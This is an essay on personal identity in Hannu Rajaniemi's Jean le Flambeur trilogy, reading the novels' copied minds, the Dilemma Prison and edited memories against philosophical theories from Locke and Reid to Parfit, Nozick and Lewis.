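# Personal identity and copied minds in Hannu Rajaniemi's Jean le Flambeur trilogy

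## The novels' world of copied minds and the question it raises

Hannu Rajaniemi's Jean le Flambeur trilogy consists of the science fiction novels *The Quantum Thief* (2010), *The Fractal Prince* (2012) and *The Causal Angel* (2014). Rajaniemi is a Finnish writer who trained in mathematics and physics and writes in English. The books take place in the solar system centuries from now, after a burst of technological change that largely destroyed the Earth. Their most important technology is uploading, in which a machine scans a brain and a computer runs the recorded mind. An upload in these novels thinks, feels pain and remembers having had a body. It is also data, so whoever holds it can copy, edit, store or delete it. The trilogy is an adventure story about a thief, and much of its plot depends on which characters count as the same person.

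### The story

*The Quantum Thief* opens in the Dilemma Prison, where millions of copies of Jean le Flambeur play deadly games against other inmates. Mieli, a warrior from the Oort Cloud at the solar system's edge, breaks one copy out. She serves Joséphine Pellegrini, one of the once-human Founders who rule the inner solar system, and hopes to get back her lost lover, Sydän, in return. Pellegrini wants Jean to steal something, but he has forgotten most of his past because he hid his memories in the Oubliette, a walking city on Mars. He recovers only some of them, and finds that the city's secret king is another copy of himself.

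In *The Fractal Prince*, the target turns out to be the Kaminari jewel, which can rewrite the laws of physics but works only for someone with pure motives. The Founder Matjek Chen has the jewel but cannot use it. He needs an upload of himself as a small child, which is buried on Earth. Jean gets to the child and escapes with him while Chen's weapons consume the planet.

In *The Causal Angel*, Jean tries to rescue Mieli from the zoku, communities descended from clans of online gamers, as war engulfs the solar system. When the jewel finally works, according to *Review Of The Quantum Thief Trilogy*, an essay on Gwern.net, the old universe ends, each warring side gets its own universe, and a door opens for every Jean, including those still in prison.

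### Three societies and what they do with minds

The novels call an uploaded human mind a "gogol". Glenn (2022), in *Hadron Age SF (37)*, explains the word as a reference to Nikolai Gogol's 1842 novel *Dead Souls*, in which a swindler buys dead serfs whose names are still on the census rolls. Landowners of the time counted their serfs as "souls". The grim allusion fits because a gogol can still be owned and put to work, though its body may have died centuries ago. In Rajaniemi (2014), *The Causal Angel (Excerpt)*, Jean regrets losing a ship's "intel gogols", which used to handle intelligence for him, much as he might regret losing a useful piece of equipment.

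The advanced civilisation in the novels relies on copied human minds because every faction fears dragons, machine intelligences far beyond the human level, enough to ban them. Rajaniemi gave a reason from outside the story in *Hannu Rajaniemi*, a 2012 Geek Chocolate interview. If uploading arrives before full artificial intelligence, or full artificial intelligence never arrives, he said, human beings will have to live in a digital world "completely incompatible with normal human values", where suffering on a massive scale is possible. He meant the darker societies in the books as counter-arguments to the wilder hopes of transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome human limits, including death.

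The darkest of these societies is the Sobornost, whose name is a Russian word for spiritual community. SciFiNow's *Interview* with Rajaniemi describes it as "a Stalinist transhuman upload collective". Its rulers, the Founders, copy minds without limit, starting with their own. According to Goldschlager's *A Puzzle Box of a Quest Fantasy* (2012), each Founder exists as a "copyclan", a population of copies that split off at different times and carry different amounts of the Founder's memory, depending on their work. A copy takes the Founder's surname in lower case, as in "a chen" or "a pellegrini". In a battle scene that Goldschlager quotes, a Sobornost commander sees through the eyes of all his "copybrothers", including the minds inside the warheads of tiny missiles.

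The Sobornost's official purpose is to abolish death by uploading every mind in the solar system and bringing back those who died too early to be uploaded. Rajaniemi took this aim from Nikolai Fedorov, a nineteenth-century Russian thinker who taught that humanity's common task was to resurrect all its dead by scientific means. He seems to have learned about Fedorov second-hand. According to the *Review Of The Quantum Thief Trilogy*, he came across Fedorov's school, Russian Cosmism, in blog posts of the mid-2000s that cited an essay by the philosopher Nikolai Berdyaev, and later in John Gray's *The Immortalization Commission*. Gray's book came out in 2011, too late to shape the first novel. The review finds only "a dash" of Cosmism in the trilogy and considers it useful mainly because it gives the Sobornost a morality foreign to both Western transhumanists and their critics.

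Fedorov's common task was to bring back the dead themselves. A perfect imitation of a dead grandmother would not fulfil it if the imitation were a new person with her memories. The Sobornost's project, even if it draws only a little on Fedorov, therefore assumes that a good enough copy of a person is that person. Its members treat this as doctrine, though philosophers still dispute it.

The zoku hold the opposite doctrine. Rajaniemi told the magazine Locus that the idea for them grew out of the no-cloning theorem of quantum mechanics, which rules out perfectly copying an arbitrary quantum state. He had been wondering what a thief could steal in a society where everything else is abundant, and things that nobody can copy seemed a good answer. Zoku members carry jewels that hold such states and gradually shape their desires. Entanglement, a correlation between separated quantum systems, links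 the jewels and therefore the members. According to the *Review Of The Quantum Thief Trilogy*, uncopyable quantum states also make each member an individual, and the Sobornost, which wants only what it can preserve in copies, rejects quantum technology with religious fervour. The zoku regard the resurrection that the Sobornost offers as death. Their view depends on the theorem and on their own further assumption that a person depends on her exact quantum state.

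People in the Oubliette still live in more or less human bodies, but they keep memories outside their heads. A shared store called the exomemory records what happens in the city, and privacy controls called gevulot let each citizen decide who may remember what. Looking something up in the exomemory feels like remembering it. In the third novel, Jean searches it for traces of Mieli's ship and suddenly recalls a tiny dot in the sky, which was seen by light-sensitive flowers on Mars, nowhere near him. Publishers Weekly's review of *The Quantum Thief* describes time as a transferable good in the city. Citizens who have spent all their time must work for a period as the Quiet, mute machines that maintain the city, before returning to human bodies. Rajaniemi told SciFiNow that he wanted to imagine a society with privacy at the centre of its technology, in response to the amount of data people now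 generate about themselves. The system is vulnerable because anyone who secretly controls the exomemory can change what citizens believe about their own lives.

### Memory, stories, games and a gentleman thief

While the third novel was still to come, Rajaniemi told Geek Chocolate that he had planned the trilogy around identity, with one theme for each book. *The Quantum Thief* is about memory, because a person's past helps define them. *The Fractal Prince* is about consciousness in the present, which the novel treats as a story people tell themselves that makes one moment seem to continue into the next. The third book would explore the future through games. Rajaniemi observed that a player can choose who to be, yet a chess player finds it almost physically difficult to make an illegal move. He gave Jewell a shorter version in *Author Interview* and added that he had a background in live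 role-playing games, where people take on invented characters.

He also told Geek Chocolate that the second book uses ideas from the philosophy of mind that he does not necessarily believe. This matters for anyone trying to draw a theory of identity from the novels, because the characters voice several theories that they stand to gain from, and Rajaniemi has not explicitly endorsed any of them.

Rajaniemi modelled his thief, Jean le Flambeur, on Arsène Lupin, the gentleman burglar whom the French writer Maurice Leblanc created in the early twentieth century. Rajaniemi read the Lupin stories in Finnish translation between the ages of eight and ten. Years later, he had imagined the Dilemma Prison and needed a sympathetic criminal to put in it. Thinking about Lupin again, he told Locus, he realised that the character was "in a way, a posthuman". Lupin is an invented identity, one of more than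 a hundred that the burglar uses across the books, and at one point he even runs the police unit that is hunting him. He sometimes tries to reform, by joining the Foreign Legion or retiring, but he always ends up as Lupin again. Rajaniemi used a line of Leblanc's as an epigraph to *The Quantum Thief*: "there comes a time when you cease to know yourself amid all these changes".

Rajaniemi's original question for the trilogy was whether Lupin could finally stop being Lupin in a future where people can edit their memories and swap their bodies.

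### Being the same person and being exactly alike

That is a question about character. Philosophers distinguish it from the similar-sounding question of persistence, which is whether a person still exists at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* points out that when people say somebody has become "a different person", they assume that he still exists and has changed. If Lupin reforms, the same man is first a thief and then an honest citizen.

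Mieli asks both questions within a few minutes in the first chapter, which Reactor published as *The Quantum Thief (Excerpt)* (2011). Back from an undercover stay in the prison, she lies in her pilot's crèche and senses that something is off. She wonders, "Was it me who was in the Prison? Or another?" and, a little later, "Did I come back the same?" The second question is about likeness, so "yes, mostly" would be a sensible answer. That answer doesn't work for the first question, which is about numerical identity, or being one and the same thing.

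Neither relation guarantees the other. Two freshly made pellegrinis may match down to the last memory, but they are still two, since someone could delete one and leave the other running. Conversely, an adult who points at a child in an old class photograph and says "that's me" can be right, even if the adult shares hardly any of the child's beliefs.

The main theories of personal identity disagree about a simple case in which a machine scans a brain, the scan or an illness destroys the original, and one upload starts up. Joséphine Pellegrini comes close to this case, because she was dying when she became an upload. The novels stipulate that uploads are conscious. Jean is one in the opening chapter, and he feels the bullets. The first pellegrini was therefore a conscious person, but even setting aside the later copies, was she Joséphine herself or a new person with Joséphine's memories?

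On the psychological view, a person continues wherever her mental life continues. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines this in two steps. A later being is psychologically connected with you if she has her mental states in large part because of the ones you have now, as a memory exists because of an earlier experience. She is psychologically continuous with you if a chain of such connections links her to you. Joséphine then survives if scanning and running a brain is the right kind of cause. Supporters of the view disagree even about copying between brains, which is a smaller step than copying a brain to a computer. Sydney Shoemaker accepts that a person could move from one brain to another if a machine copied over her complete mental contents, but Peter Unger does not.

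The biological view, or animalism, holds that a person is a living organism, which lasts as long as processes such as metabolism and circulation continue. Joséphine's processes stopped, so on this view she died. The pellegrini who woke up might still be a person, since animalism does not require every person to be an animal, but she would be a new one. Olson (2003), in *An Argument for Animalism*, concedes that the view is "deeply unpopular". One awkward result is that if surgeons moved your brain into another body, you would be the body left without a brain. Defenders of animalism reply that the human animal sitting in your chair has a working brain and appears to think. If you are something other than that animal, there are two thinkers in the chair, and it is hard to see how you could tell which of them you are.

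According to the further-fact view, personal identity is a fact over and above any facts about brains, bodies or mental states. Physical or mental continuity is evidence that a person has survived, but it may not prove it. Some who hold this view believe in souls, though the view does not require them. On this view, the pellegrini's memories are evidence that Joséphine survived, but even a complete record of the scan and of the program running afterwards would not settle whether she did.

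Professional philosophers lean towards the first of these theories, the psychological view, but away from the conclusion that the Sobornost draws from it. Bourget and Chalmers polled 1,785 English-speaking philosophers for *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*. In PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 44% accept or lean towards the psychological view, 19% the biological view and 15% the further-fact view, while 32% gave some other answer. Yet when asked about replacing a brain with a digital emulation, 54% called it death and 27% called it survival. Opinion was more evenly split on a teletransporter that rebuilds the traveller out of new matter, with 40% for death and 35% for survival. Fewer people answered the uploading question, so the figures are not exactly comparable, but the gap is wide. Some of those who hold the psychological view presumably think that uploading would not preserve the psychological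 connection that identity requires, or doubt that an emulation would have a mind at all.

Goldwater (2021), in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, sees a more basic problem. The leading theories of identity treat a mind as a concrete particular, a single thing like one printed volume. Uploading sends information, and Goldwater argues that a mind could travel that way only if it were an abstract object, like the text that all the printed volumes share. Rajaniemi uses a similar image in *The Causal Angel*, where Jean's ship carries the people of a lost city as blue and silver books on its shelves. A text can have any number of copies, so if Goldwater is right, whatever allows Joséphine to survive as one upload would also allow a thousand simultaneous uploads to be instances of her.

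## Copies, edited copies and partials

The Dilemma Prison is a ring of diamond-like material almost a thousand kilometres across, far out in Neptune's orbit. Its wardens, the Archons, use copying as a method of reform, and a thousand copies of one person would be few there. The first chapter of *The Quantum Thief*, which Reactor published, gives enough of the rules to show how the method works.

### How the Prison works

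Each inmate sits in a glass cell in a huge grid and plays the prisoner's dilemma against the neighbours. In this game theory problem, each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. On the day the novel opens, the players have guns. Both do well if neither shoots, and it "hurts a little" if both do. A player who holds fire while the other shoots does worst. One of Jean's opponents, a many-eyed military mind called a warmind, has already shot him fourteen thousand times.

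Each time a player dies, the Archons revive him for the next game with a slightly altered neural make-up, which Jean feels as "a rough edge". At the end of a round, they compare scores. If a player has beaten his neighbours, copies of him take over their cells and erase them. The Archons expect cooperators to do well over many games, so that their copies spread.

This is natural selection, with the Archons supplying the mutations. They call the result rehabilitation, but selection can make a population more cooperative without making any one prisoner more cooperative. A Jean who always shoots may lose his cell to a milder Jean. The Archons have reformed a thief only if the milder Jean is the same man; otherwise they have killed him and kept somebody nicer. Jean doesn't take much comfort in his copies. He shows no surprise at seeing "another me" in the next cell, yet he expects "oblivion for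 real" when his score is low.

### One Jean out, several million in

The Jean whom Mieli rescues wakes in a new body aboard her ship, and she tells him that "several million" of him are still inside. To keep things simple, suppose the Prison duplicated Jean shortly before the escape. Call the man before the duplication early Jean, and the two men afterwards free Jean and jailed Jean. Both remember early Jean's life as their own, so on the psychological view they have equally good claims to be him. But then:

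1. Free Jean is early Jean.
2. Jailed Jean is early Jean.
3. So free Jean is jailed Jean.

The conclusion follows because identity is transitive, so two things that are each identical to a third are identical to each other. But it is false, because one man is on a ship and the other is in a cell waiting for the next bullet. Philosophers call this kind of case branching, or fission.

Bernard Williams introduced the argument in the 1950s with a man named Charles, who wakes up with what seem to be Guy Fawkes's memories. If this could happen to Charles, it could also happen to his brother Robert, and they can't both be Fawkes. Williams concluded that memory and character are never enough for identity, even when only one person claims it, and that identity also requires a continuing body. On this view both premises are false, at least for free Jean and for any jailed Jean that the Prison made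 by copying. But the Prison is a single machine running millions of minds, so bodily continuity can't tell them apart. Williams would probably say that Jean died when he lost his original human body, long before the Archons captured him. Nothing in the novels refutes this, but it implies that every character who cares about finding the right Jean is making a mistake.

In *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), Robert Nozick proposed that a later person is you if he continues you closely enough and more closely than anyone else does. You can therefore survive as a copy, but if two candidates tie, neither is you. Jailed Jean still runs on the old machine, while free Jean has a body whose face looks wrong to him in the mirror, so jailed Jean may well be the closer continuer. If so, Mieli has rescued the wrong man. But if the warmind had won a round just before the escape and erased jailed Jean,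 free Jean would have been the right man, even though his thoughts and body would have been exactly the same.

Nozick accepted this consequence and pointed out that groups already work this way. Whether a few exiled philosophers in Istanbul are still the Vienna Circle can depend on whether a larger group of members is meeting somewhere else. That seems fine for a discussion group, where the answer affects little besides the name, but it is much harder to believe that whether Jean wakes up can depend on who else exists.

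David Lewis kept identity by counting more than one person before the split. In *Survival and Identity* (1976), he treated a person as a series of stages over time, much as a road is made up of stretches. Two roads can share a stretch before they fork. On this view, free Jean and jailed Jean were always two people, who shared a cell and a train of thought until the Prison split them. "Early Jean" names the part they shared, so the contradiction never arises. However, the number of people in a cell today then depends on who wins tomorrow's games, and millions of people may be speaking when Jean points a finger at his neighbour and says "I cooperate".

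Derek Parfit objected that Lewis's account deals poorly with the wish to survive. Suppose jailed Jean dies soon after the split and free Jean lives for centuries. Before the split they shared a single wish to go on living. Lewis answered that this wish amounts to wanting at least one of them to survive, so free Jean's long life fulfils it, but jailed Jean could fairly complain that this isn't what he wanted.

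In *Branching Is Not a Bug; It's a Feature*, Mark Walker rejects Lewis's "multiple occupancy" and allows branching by distinguishing types from tokens. The word "thief" printed twice on a page is one type and two tokens. Free Jean and jailed Jean would be two tokens of one type, much as Goldwater treats uploads of one mind as copies of one text. Walker is interested in responsibility, and the Prison is a good test because millions of tokens there are serving one thief's sentence. The type/token account explains why it might make sense to hold them all responsible for thefts from before they split. It doesn't explain what any one of them should fear, because only individual tokens can be hurt.

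On Parfit's view, early Jean has no reason to mind losing his identity. Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that people who want to survive want psychological connection and continuity with someone in the future. Early Jean would have that if free Jean were his only successor, and he still has it when jailed Jean exists too. The lecture notes *PHL471* summarise Parfit's proposal as replacing identity with psychological continuity. They compare questions about personal identity with asking whether England before Magna Carta is the same country as England after the Second World War, which may have no interesting answer.

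When free Jean announces that he has become too virtuous to steal, Mieli tells her ship to throw him out and says she will "go back for another one". The replacement would share all of Jean's life up to the split, so Jean would lose only what has happened since. Parfit discussed a similar case, in which a traveller with a few days to live knows that a replica of him is safe on Mars, and thought this nearly as good as ordinary survival. Jean evidently disagrees, because he gives in at once. His fear doesn't refute Parfit, who admitted that his arguments did not entirely remove his own doubts.

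Parfit's reply is the best of the four for the Prison. It gives early Jean a reason to care about both of his successors, and it doesn't make free Jean's survival depend on what happens in somebody else's cell. It can also accommodate the Archons' edits, because psychological connection can weaken gradually. Its weakness is that it makes Jean's terror of being thrown out look mostly mistaken.

Michael Cerullo defends a bolder theory, branching identity, which accepts the first two steps of the argument. He holds that consciousness continues wherever psychological structure continues, even in several places at once, so early Jean would wake up both in the cell and on the ship. But if this is strict identity, the false conclusion still follows, and if it is something looser, it is hard to see what the theory adds to Parfit's. Free Jean and jailed Jean would report the same memories whichever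 theory were true.

### Whether the method of copying matters

The Prison makes its duplicates while the original is still running. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, calls the equivalent procedure for brains non-destructive uploading. In destructive uploading, the scan destroys the brain, for example when a machine freezes it and analyses it slice by slice. In gradual uploading, artificial parts replace the brain a little at a time while the person stays alive.

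The three methods support opposite conclusions. If a machine scans you and leaves you unharmed, it is natural to say that you are still in your original body and the upload is someone else. Killing you afterwards wouldn't turn the upload into you, so destructive uploading seems to be death. But you would presumably survive having one tiny part of your brain replaced, and then the next. If gradual uploading preserves you, and speeding it up makes no difference at any point, then doing it all at once should preserve you too. Chalmers thinks both arguments have force and that gradual uploading is the safest choice.

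In *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, Wiley and Koene (2015) compare the two methods with an imaginary procedure that replaces the whole brain instantly. They find no relevant difference between that procedure and either method, so they conclude that both methods preserve identity or neither does. Their argument doesn't settle whether Joséphine Pellegrini survived, but it does rule out the
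 claim that she died only because the procedure was too quick.

### Mieli comes back

Mieli is unsure whether she was ever in the Prison. She committed a crime so that the Archons would catch her, then spent what felt like an eternity in a cell, wrapped in a memory of Sydän. Her body had been waiting on the ship for months. Now she feels an edge in her mind, "like something has been cut and pasted in place".

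This could be a merger, in which the pellegrini added the prison memories to those of a Mieli who stayed asleep in the waiting body, or the mind from the Prison could have replaced whatever was in that body before. The pasted edge fits a merger a little better. But Mieli also remembers "waking up in a new body", which suggests that the Mieli from the Prison is the one lying in the crèche. The ship complains that it waited "all alone", so there was probably no second Mieli awake on board whose memories of those months would need combining with hers. The chapter doesn't settle the matter. If it was a merger, the woman in the crèche may remember a cell she never sat in, whereas a replacement would mean that she did sit in it but has to ask whether she is the woman who set out.

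The pellegrini answers by touching her cheek. The edge vanishes, and she tells Mieli that one day she will stop "worrying about who is who" and realise "that they are all you". As a claim about numerical identity, this has the same problem as the case of the two Jeans. It works better as advice to stop caring about identity, which is close to Parfit's view. But Parfit gave arguments, while the pellegrini has just edited Mieli's mind so that the question no longer hurts. Mieli's relief is real, but it isn't evidence that the pellegrini is right. Mieli could have had her own Sobornost implants suppress the feeling, but had decided against it because an Oortian warrior wouldn't do that.

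Late in *The Quantum Thief*, Mieli also gives the pellegrini the right to make gogols of her, in return for permission to rescue Jean and the Oubliette, and so gives up being the only Mieli. The fan-written wiki TV Tropes describes the Sobornost as recognising only the original of a mind as a person and treating later copies as slaves to alter at will. If the new Mielis are all her, she has traded herself away many times over. If they are other people, she has traded away the lives of people who could not object because they did not yet exist, although each of them would remember agreeing. The published excerpts and reviews do not make clear what Pellegrini then did with the copies.

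### Partial copies

Pellegrini could copy only part of Mieli. A mind that guides a missile, for example, could use Mieli's reflexes without her grief for Sydän. "Partial" is a convenient word for such a copy, but it isn't clear that Rajaniemi uses it as a term of his own. John Clute, reviewing the first novel for Strange Horizons (2010), guessed that gogols were clones or "partial iterations" of their sources. The fan-made *Wiki/Glossary for The Quantum Thief / The Fractal Prince / Jean le Flambeur* explains "gogol" but has no entry for "partial". Plot summaries call Mieli's copies gogols. In the opening of the third novel, Rajaniemi uses the same word for edited minds and for a ship's specialised intelligence staff, so it probably covers incomplete copies too.

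The parts missing from a partial copy would depend on its job. It might have no memories from before it started work, or be unable to want anything except to finish. Numerical identity doesn't come in degrees, so a copy with a tenth of Mieli's mind isn't one-tenth Mieli. If Mieli is alive elsewhere, she and the copy are two individuals, however much they share.

Psychological connectedness comes in degrees. Parfit called it strong if there were at least half as many direct connections as hold from one day to the next in almost everybody's life. He counted only strong connectedness as a link in the chain of psychological continuity. By this measure, a partial with a tenth of Mieli's connections isn't psychologically continuous with her, though Parfit knew that any precise cut-off would be somewhat arbitrary.

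The Archons' small edits show how much connectedness a mind can lose while remaining continuous with the original. Suppose, with an invented number, that each revival randomly altered one in ten thousand of Jean's connections to the man who entered the Prison. After fourteen thousand deaths, the untouched share would be 0.9999 to the power of 14,000, or about a quarter. Jean would still be continuous with that man, because each revival changed almost nothing. A partial made in a single step from 40% of the original's mind would keep more of him but fail the test for continuity. Parfit thought connectedness mattered more than continuity, and on that view the original thief has more reason to care about the partial than about the revived Jean.

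### The All-Defector

The other Jean in the next cell is lounging by a pool with one of Jean's favourite Lupin novels. He offers to help with the missing points. Jean walks over, relieved, and points a finger instead of the gun. The other Jean shoots him. The shooter is the All-Defector, a thing from prison legend that never cooperates and "always appears as you".

It makes sense to trust a real copy of yourself, because if it thinks just as you do, it will probably cooperate when you do. The All-Defector exploits this reasoning by looking and joking like Jean without making his choices, and Jean notices that something is "not quite right" a moment too late. So far, the creature isn't Jean on any serious theory of identity, because it has his appearance but its mind doesn't descend from his.

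Reimer (2020), in *Book Review*, describes the All-Defector in the third novel as the ultimate game player, which wins because it can simulate other minds perfectly. According to TV Tropes, it loses because its simulation of Jean is enough like him to break free. In these novels, a detailed enough model of a mind is itself a mind once it is running, so the All-Defector creates another Jean by predicting him so accurately.

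Whether this new Jean continues the old one depends on what kind of cause his memories must have. An upload made from a scan has Jean's memories because the machine recorded them. A model could have the same memories because the All-Defector worked out from Jean's behaviour what he must remember. Parfit thought any cause was enough, provided the psychological connections held. Someone stricter could say that the simulated Jean is a new person with accurate beliefs about someone else's past. On either view, the All-Defector itself is no more Jean than the Prison is.

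### The boy and the Founder

The four-year-old Matjek Chen in *The Causal Angel* is a backup. The last real thing he remembers is going with his parents to an upload insurance company. He then spent an endless afternoon on a beach in a virtual world called a jannah. According to TV Tropes, his memory reset every few minutes so that he wouldn't notice he was alone. The original boy grew up and became the Founder whose Dragons destroyed the Earth. In Chalmers's terms, this was a non-destructive upload, and the two branches then spent centuries apart.

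The boy shares Chen's childhood up to the age of four and nothing later. He was scanned before the Founder had done anything, so he can't be guilty of what Chen did to the Earth, or of taking Jean's brain apart "neuron by neuron", though Jean still finds his stare uncomfortable. Publishers Weekly's review of *The Causal Angel* calls him a "former nemesis", "now reincarnated as a child", which wrongly suggests that he is the Founder come back. Jean makes a similar slip when he refers to Chen as the boy's "future self", since this boy was never going to become him.

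Chen is psychologically very different from the child he used to be. The backup is much closer to that child, and on the day of the scan the two would have been hard to tell apart by their thoughts. Yet most people would say that the child grew up to be Chen. Nozick's theory would have to weigh the backup's likeness to the child against Chen's unbroken history, and it does not specify how much each should count. Parfit would say that the four-year-old in the insurance office had reason to care about both futures, and that there is no further question about which one was really his.

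Matjek has just finished C. S. Lewis's *The Last Battle* and worked out that he might be dead, like the children in the book. Jean considers rolling the boy's gogol back a few days, so that he would forget both the book and Jean, and giving him his beach again. On Parfit's view, this would break few psychological connections, and nearly everything that matters would survive. But Jean won't make Matjek "an edited gogol like me", and he won't build "a prison for the boy". Both objections would hold even if exactly the same boy woke up on the beach. The Archons edited Jean without asking him, and he would still be doing the same to Matjek. When Matjek asks whether he will remember Jean after he goes home, Jean promises that he will.

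## Lost memories and Jean's other selves

Jean won't cut a few days out of Matjek's memory, but before he went to prison, he hid much of his own past in the Oubliette and left Mars without it. On Mieli's ship, in the chapter that Reactor published, he compares trying to remember to poking a loose tooth with his tongue: "It feels like something has been stolen." When the ship asks why he was in the Prison, he dodges the question, apparently because he doesn't know.

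### How the Oubliette stores memories

An oubliette is a dungeon whose only opening is a hole in the ceiling, and the word comes from the French for "to forget". According to Deighton (2012), in *The Quantum Thief by Hannu Rajaniemi*, the people of Rajaniemi's Oubliette have ordinary memories as well as the exomemory, which records even their thoughts and dreams. Their privacy controls are called gevulot, from a Hebrew word for borders. A citizen opens her gevulot a little to talk to somebody, and she can also share a "co-memory", a packet of information for the other person to remember. The controls also work retroactively, so what someone remembers of a party may depend on permissions that the other guests can change later. Gizmodo describes citizens so protective of their privacy that they edit other people's memories of them.

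The city's hidden rulers, the cryptarchs, have a master key to gevulot, which citizens believe is secure. They use it to rewrite the exomemory. They can also reach the memories inside people's heads, because the city takes charge of a citizen's mind whenever her time runs out. Everyone remembers a Revolution that overthrew the King of Mars. Isidore Beautrelet, a young amateur detective, discovers that this history is a lie, that the city began as a prison, and that the King still rules it.

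Surridge (2012), in *The Quantum Thief: A Review*, finds such a grand conspiracy improbable because somebody would have noticed something. The objection is weaker than usual here because the city's rulers can edit whatever people notice. One rich citizen, Christian Unruh, works out the truth and is so shocked that he gives up his remaining time early.

### The Quiet

Each citizen wears a Watch that holds the Time she has left to spend. When it runs out, her mind goes into one of the Quiet, and officials called the Resurrection Men store her body until her term ends. Some of the Quiet carry the walking city, while others defend it or work as its civil servants. In his Strange Horizons review, John Clute calls the change "very similar to dying", but not really death, because the Quiet come back.

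A break in consciousness doesn't by itself end a person, or nobody would survive a general anaesthetic. But nobody is awake under an anaesthetic, whereas a Quiet machine has at least part of the citizen's mind and works the whole time. The Quiet show little interest in anything outside their jobs, though they seem to keep traces of their old personalities. If most of the mind goes into the machine and comes back, the psychological view implies that the citizen has spent years as a machine. Clute suggests that the machine may get only a "partial render" of the mind, in which case the citizen may be absent while a partial does her work.

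On the biological view, she never becomes a machine. She is an organism, and the organism is in storage, so somebody else works off her debt. The view fits this case better than it fit Joséphine Pellegrini's, because the same body wakes up at the end. Its supporters would still have to decide whether a stored body counts as a living organism if its metabolism has stopped.

John Locke imagined something close to the Quiet in the chapter on identity that he added to *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* in 1694. He thought that if one consciousness acted by turns in two bodies, it would be the same person in both, much as a man is the same man in two suits of clothes. For Locke, then, a citizen who returns from the Quiet is the person who held up the street if she remembers doing it, and a different person if she doesn't.

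Criminals known as gogol pirates kill citizens to steal and enslave their minds, which horrifies the city. Deighton thinks being a Quiet differs from this "only in degree". The difference is large, since a Quiet gets her body back and a pirate's victim does not. However, citizens' consent to the arrangement is worth less than they think, because it rests on a history their rulers invented, and the same rulers can alter their minds during the transfer.

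### Paul Sernine and the nine Watches

Jean once lived in the Oubliette as an architect named Paul Sernine. The name is an anagram of Arsène Lupin, Leblanc's burglar, who uses it in the novel *813*. Sernine was Raymonde's lover and hoped to stop being a thief and settle down with her. His drinking companion Isaac, a rabbi, gave him the idea of locking up his toys.

Sernine locked his memories in a memory palace. The term usually refers to a memorisation technique, which Rajaniemi explains in the EU-China International Literary Festival's *Consciousness loops can actually inhabit another person's consciousness*. You imagine a building and put a striking image in a particular spot for each thing you want to remember. Rajaniemi liked the idea of memory as a physical place, and Sernine, an architect, put up nine real buildings. He also made nine Watches, named after the Dignities of God, such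 as Goodness, Wisdom and Truth, and gave them to nine friends. To get all his memories back, he would have to fire a revolver nine times. Each shot would drain one friend's Watch and send that friend into the Quiet permanently.

The lock seems designed to test character. A reformed Jean would leave his friends alone, so only a Jean who had failed to become what Sernine hoped to be could recover the whole past. The lock is also an odd thing for a reforming man to build, because it turns nine people who had received a present into hostages.

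Sernine's reform didn't last, and he left both Raymonde and Mars. The *Review Of The Quantum Thief Trilogy* quotes a 2010 Guardian interview in which Rajaniemi said that Lupin is "imprisoned by some higher order of rules, rules of identity".

When Jean returns with Mieli about twenty years later, other people restore his past bit by bit through gevulot. He learns about Sernine, Raymonde and the revolver. He escapes from Mars with a mysterious box he had hidden there, but without most of his memories. In the second novel, as Goldschlager points out, he is no longer sure he has the right to call himself Jean le Flambeur, and he doesn't much like what he has recovered of his earlier self.

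### Whether Jean has to remember being Sernine

Goldschlager, reviewing that novel for the Los Angeles Review of Books, asks how much memory someone needs to continue a particular personality, but leaves the question open. On the related question of what makes someone the same person, Locke held that a person's identity reaches back only as far as her consciousness can extend to past thoughts and actions. By this standard, Jean isn't the person who built the lock, because he has no memory of building it.

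Locke saw that this would sound wrong and discussed the case of someone who permanently loses part of his memory. Locke said that this man is still the same human being but not the same person who did the things he has forgotten. He thought of "person" as a legal and moral term, for deciding who deserves praise or punishment. Raymonde might disagree, since she has a grievance against Jean whether or not he remembers leaving her.

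Jean can still recover his memories from the palace, but only by firing nine shots. If Locke's "can" includes anything Jean could remember, whatever the harm, he has been Sernine all along. If it includes only what he could recall now by trying, he isn't Sernine yet, but would become him by firing those shots. It is hard to believe that firing a gun could make Jean the man who abandoned Raymonde twenty years earlier.

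Thomas Reid published the best-known objection to Locke in 1785. A boy is flogged for robbing an orchard. He grows up to be a brave officer who captures an enemy standard, and in old age he becomes a general. The officer remembers the flogging. The general remembers capturing the standard but has completely forgotten the flogging. By Locke's test:

1. The general is the officer, because he remembers capturing the standard.
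2. The officer is the boy, because he remembers the flogging.
3. So the general is the boy.
4. But the general is not the boy, because he doesn't remember the flogging.

Jean's memory gap is in the middle of his life, which leads to the same contradiction in a different way. As he dies in the Prison, he sees a boy lying in desert sand and planning to rob a robot. If this is a real childhood memory and Sernine had it too, then by Locke's test Jean and Sernine are both the boy, so Jean is Sernine. But Jean doesn't remember being Sernine, so by the same test he is not Sernine.

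The usual repair is to let memories overlap like the links of a chain. The general can be the same person as the boy without remembering the orchard, because he remembers being the officer and the officer remembered being the boy. This solves the problem for Reid's general but not for Jean. If Sernine removed all his memories of Mars at once, the man who left the next morning could remember a desert from his childhood but nothing of the previous evening. The chain of memories leading back from that man would not include Sernine.

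In 1941, H. P. Grice proposed a looser chain of memories, in which links can run in both directions. This connects Jean to Sernine through the boy, whose experiences both men remembered. But another man in the Oubliette probably remembers the boy's desert too, so the chain would also connect Jean to him.

### Jean le Roi

The secret King of Mars is Jean le Roi, another version of Jean. He seems to have arrived with the city's first prisoners and risen to power after they rebelled. When the two meet, le Roi says they were cellmates in the Santé prison on Earth. Jean doubts it, and le Roi adds "after a fashion". Goldschlager calls him a "cruel megalomaniac", and Jean can't stand him. After Sernine left Mars, le Roi began a relationship with Raymonde and fathered Isidore, but convinced everyone, including Raymonde, that the boy was Sernine's.

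If Grice's memory links to a shared childhood are enough to make Jean the same person as Sernine, they make le Roi the same person as Sernine too. But le Roi and Sernine lived in the city at the same time, so they were two people by then. Childhood memories can show that both men descend from one boy, but not which of them later hid his past.

Parfit's chain handles this case better than memory alone, because it also counts intentions, beliefs and character traits. The man who left Mars still had most of Sernine's skills and tastes, and he had them because Sernine had them the evening before. Whatever le Roi has in common with Sernine comes from before they separated. Jean therefore has a better claim than le Roi to be the man who hid the memories, although the jailed copies of Jean share that claim.

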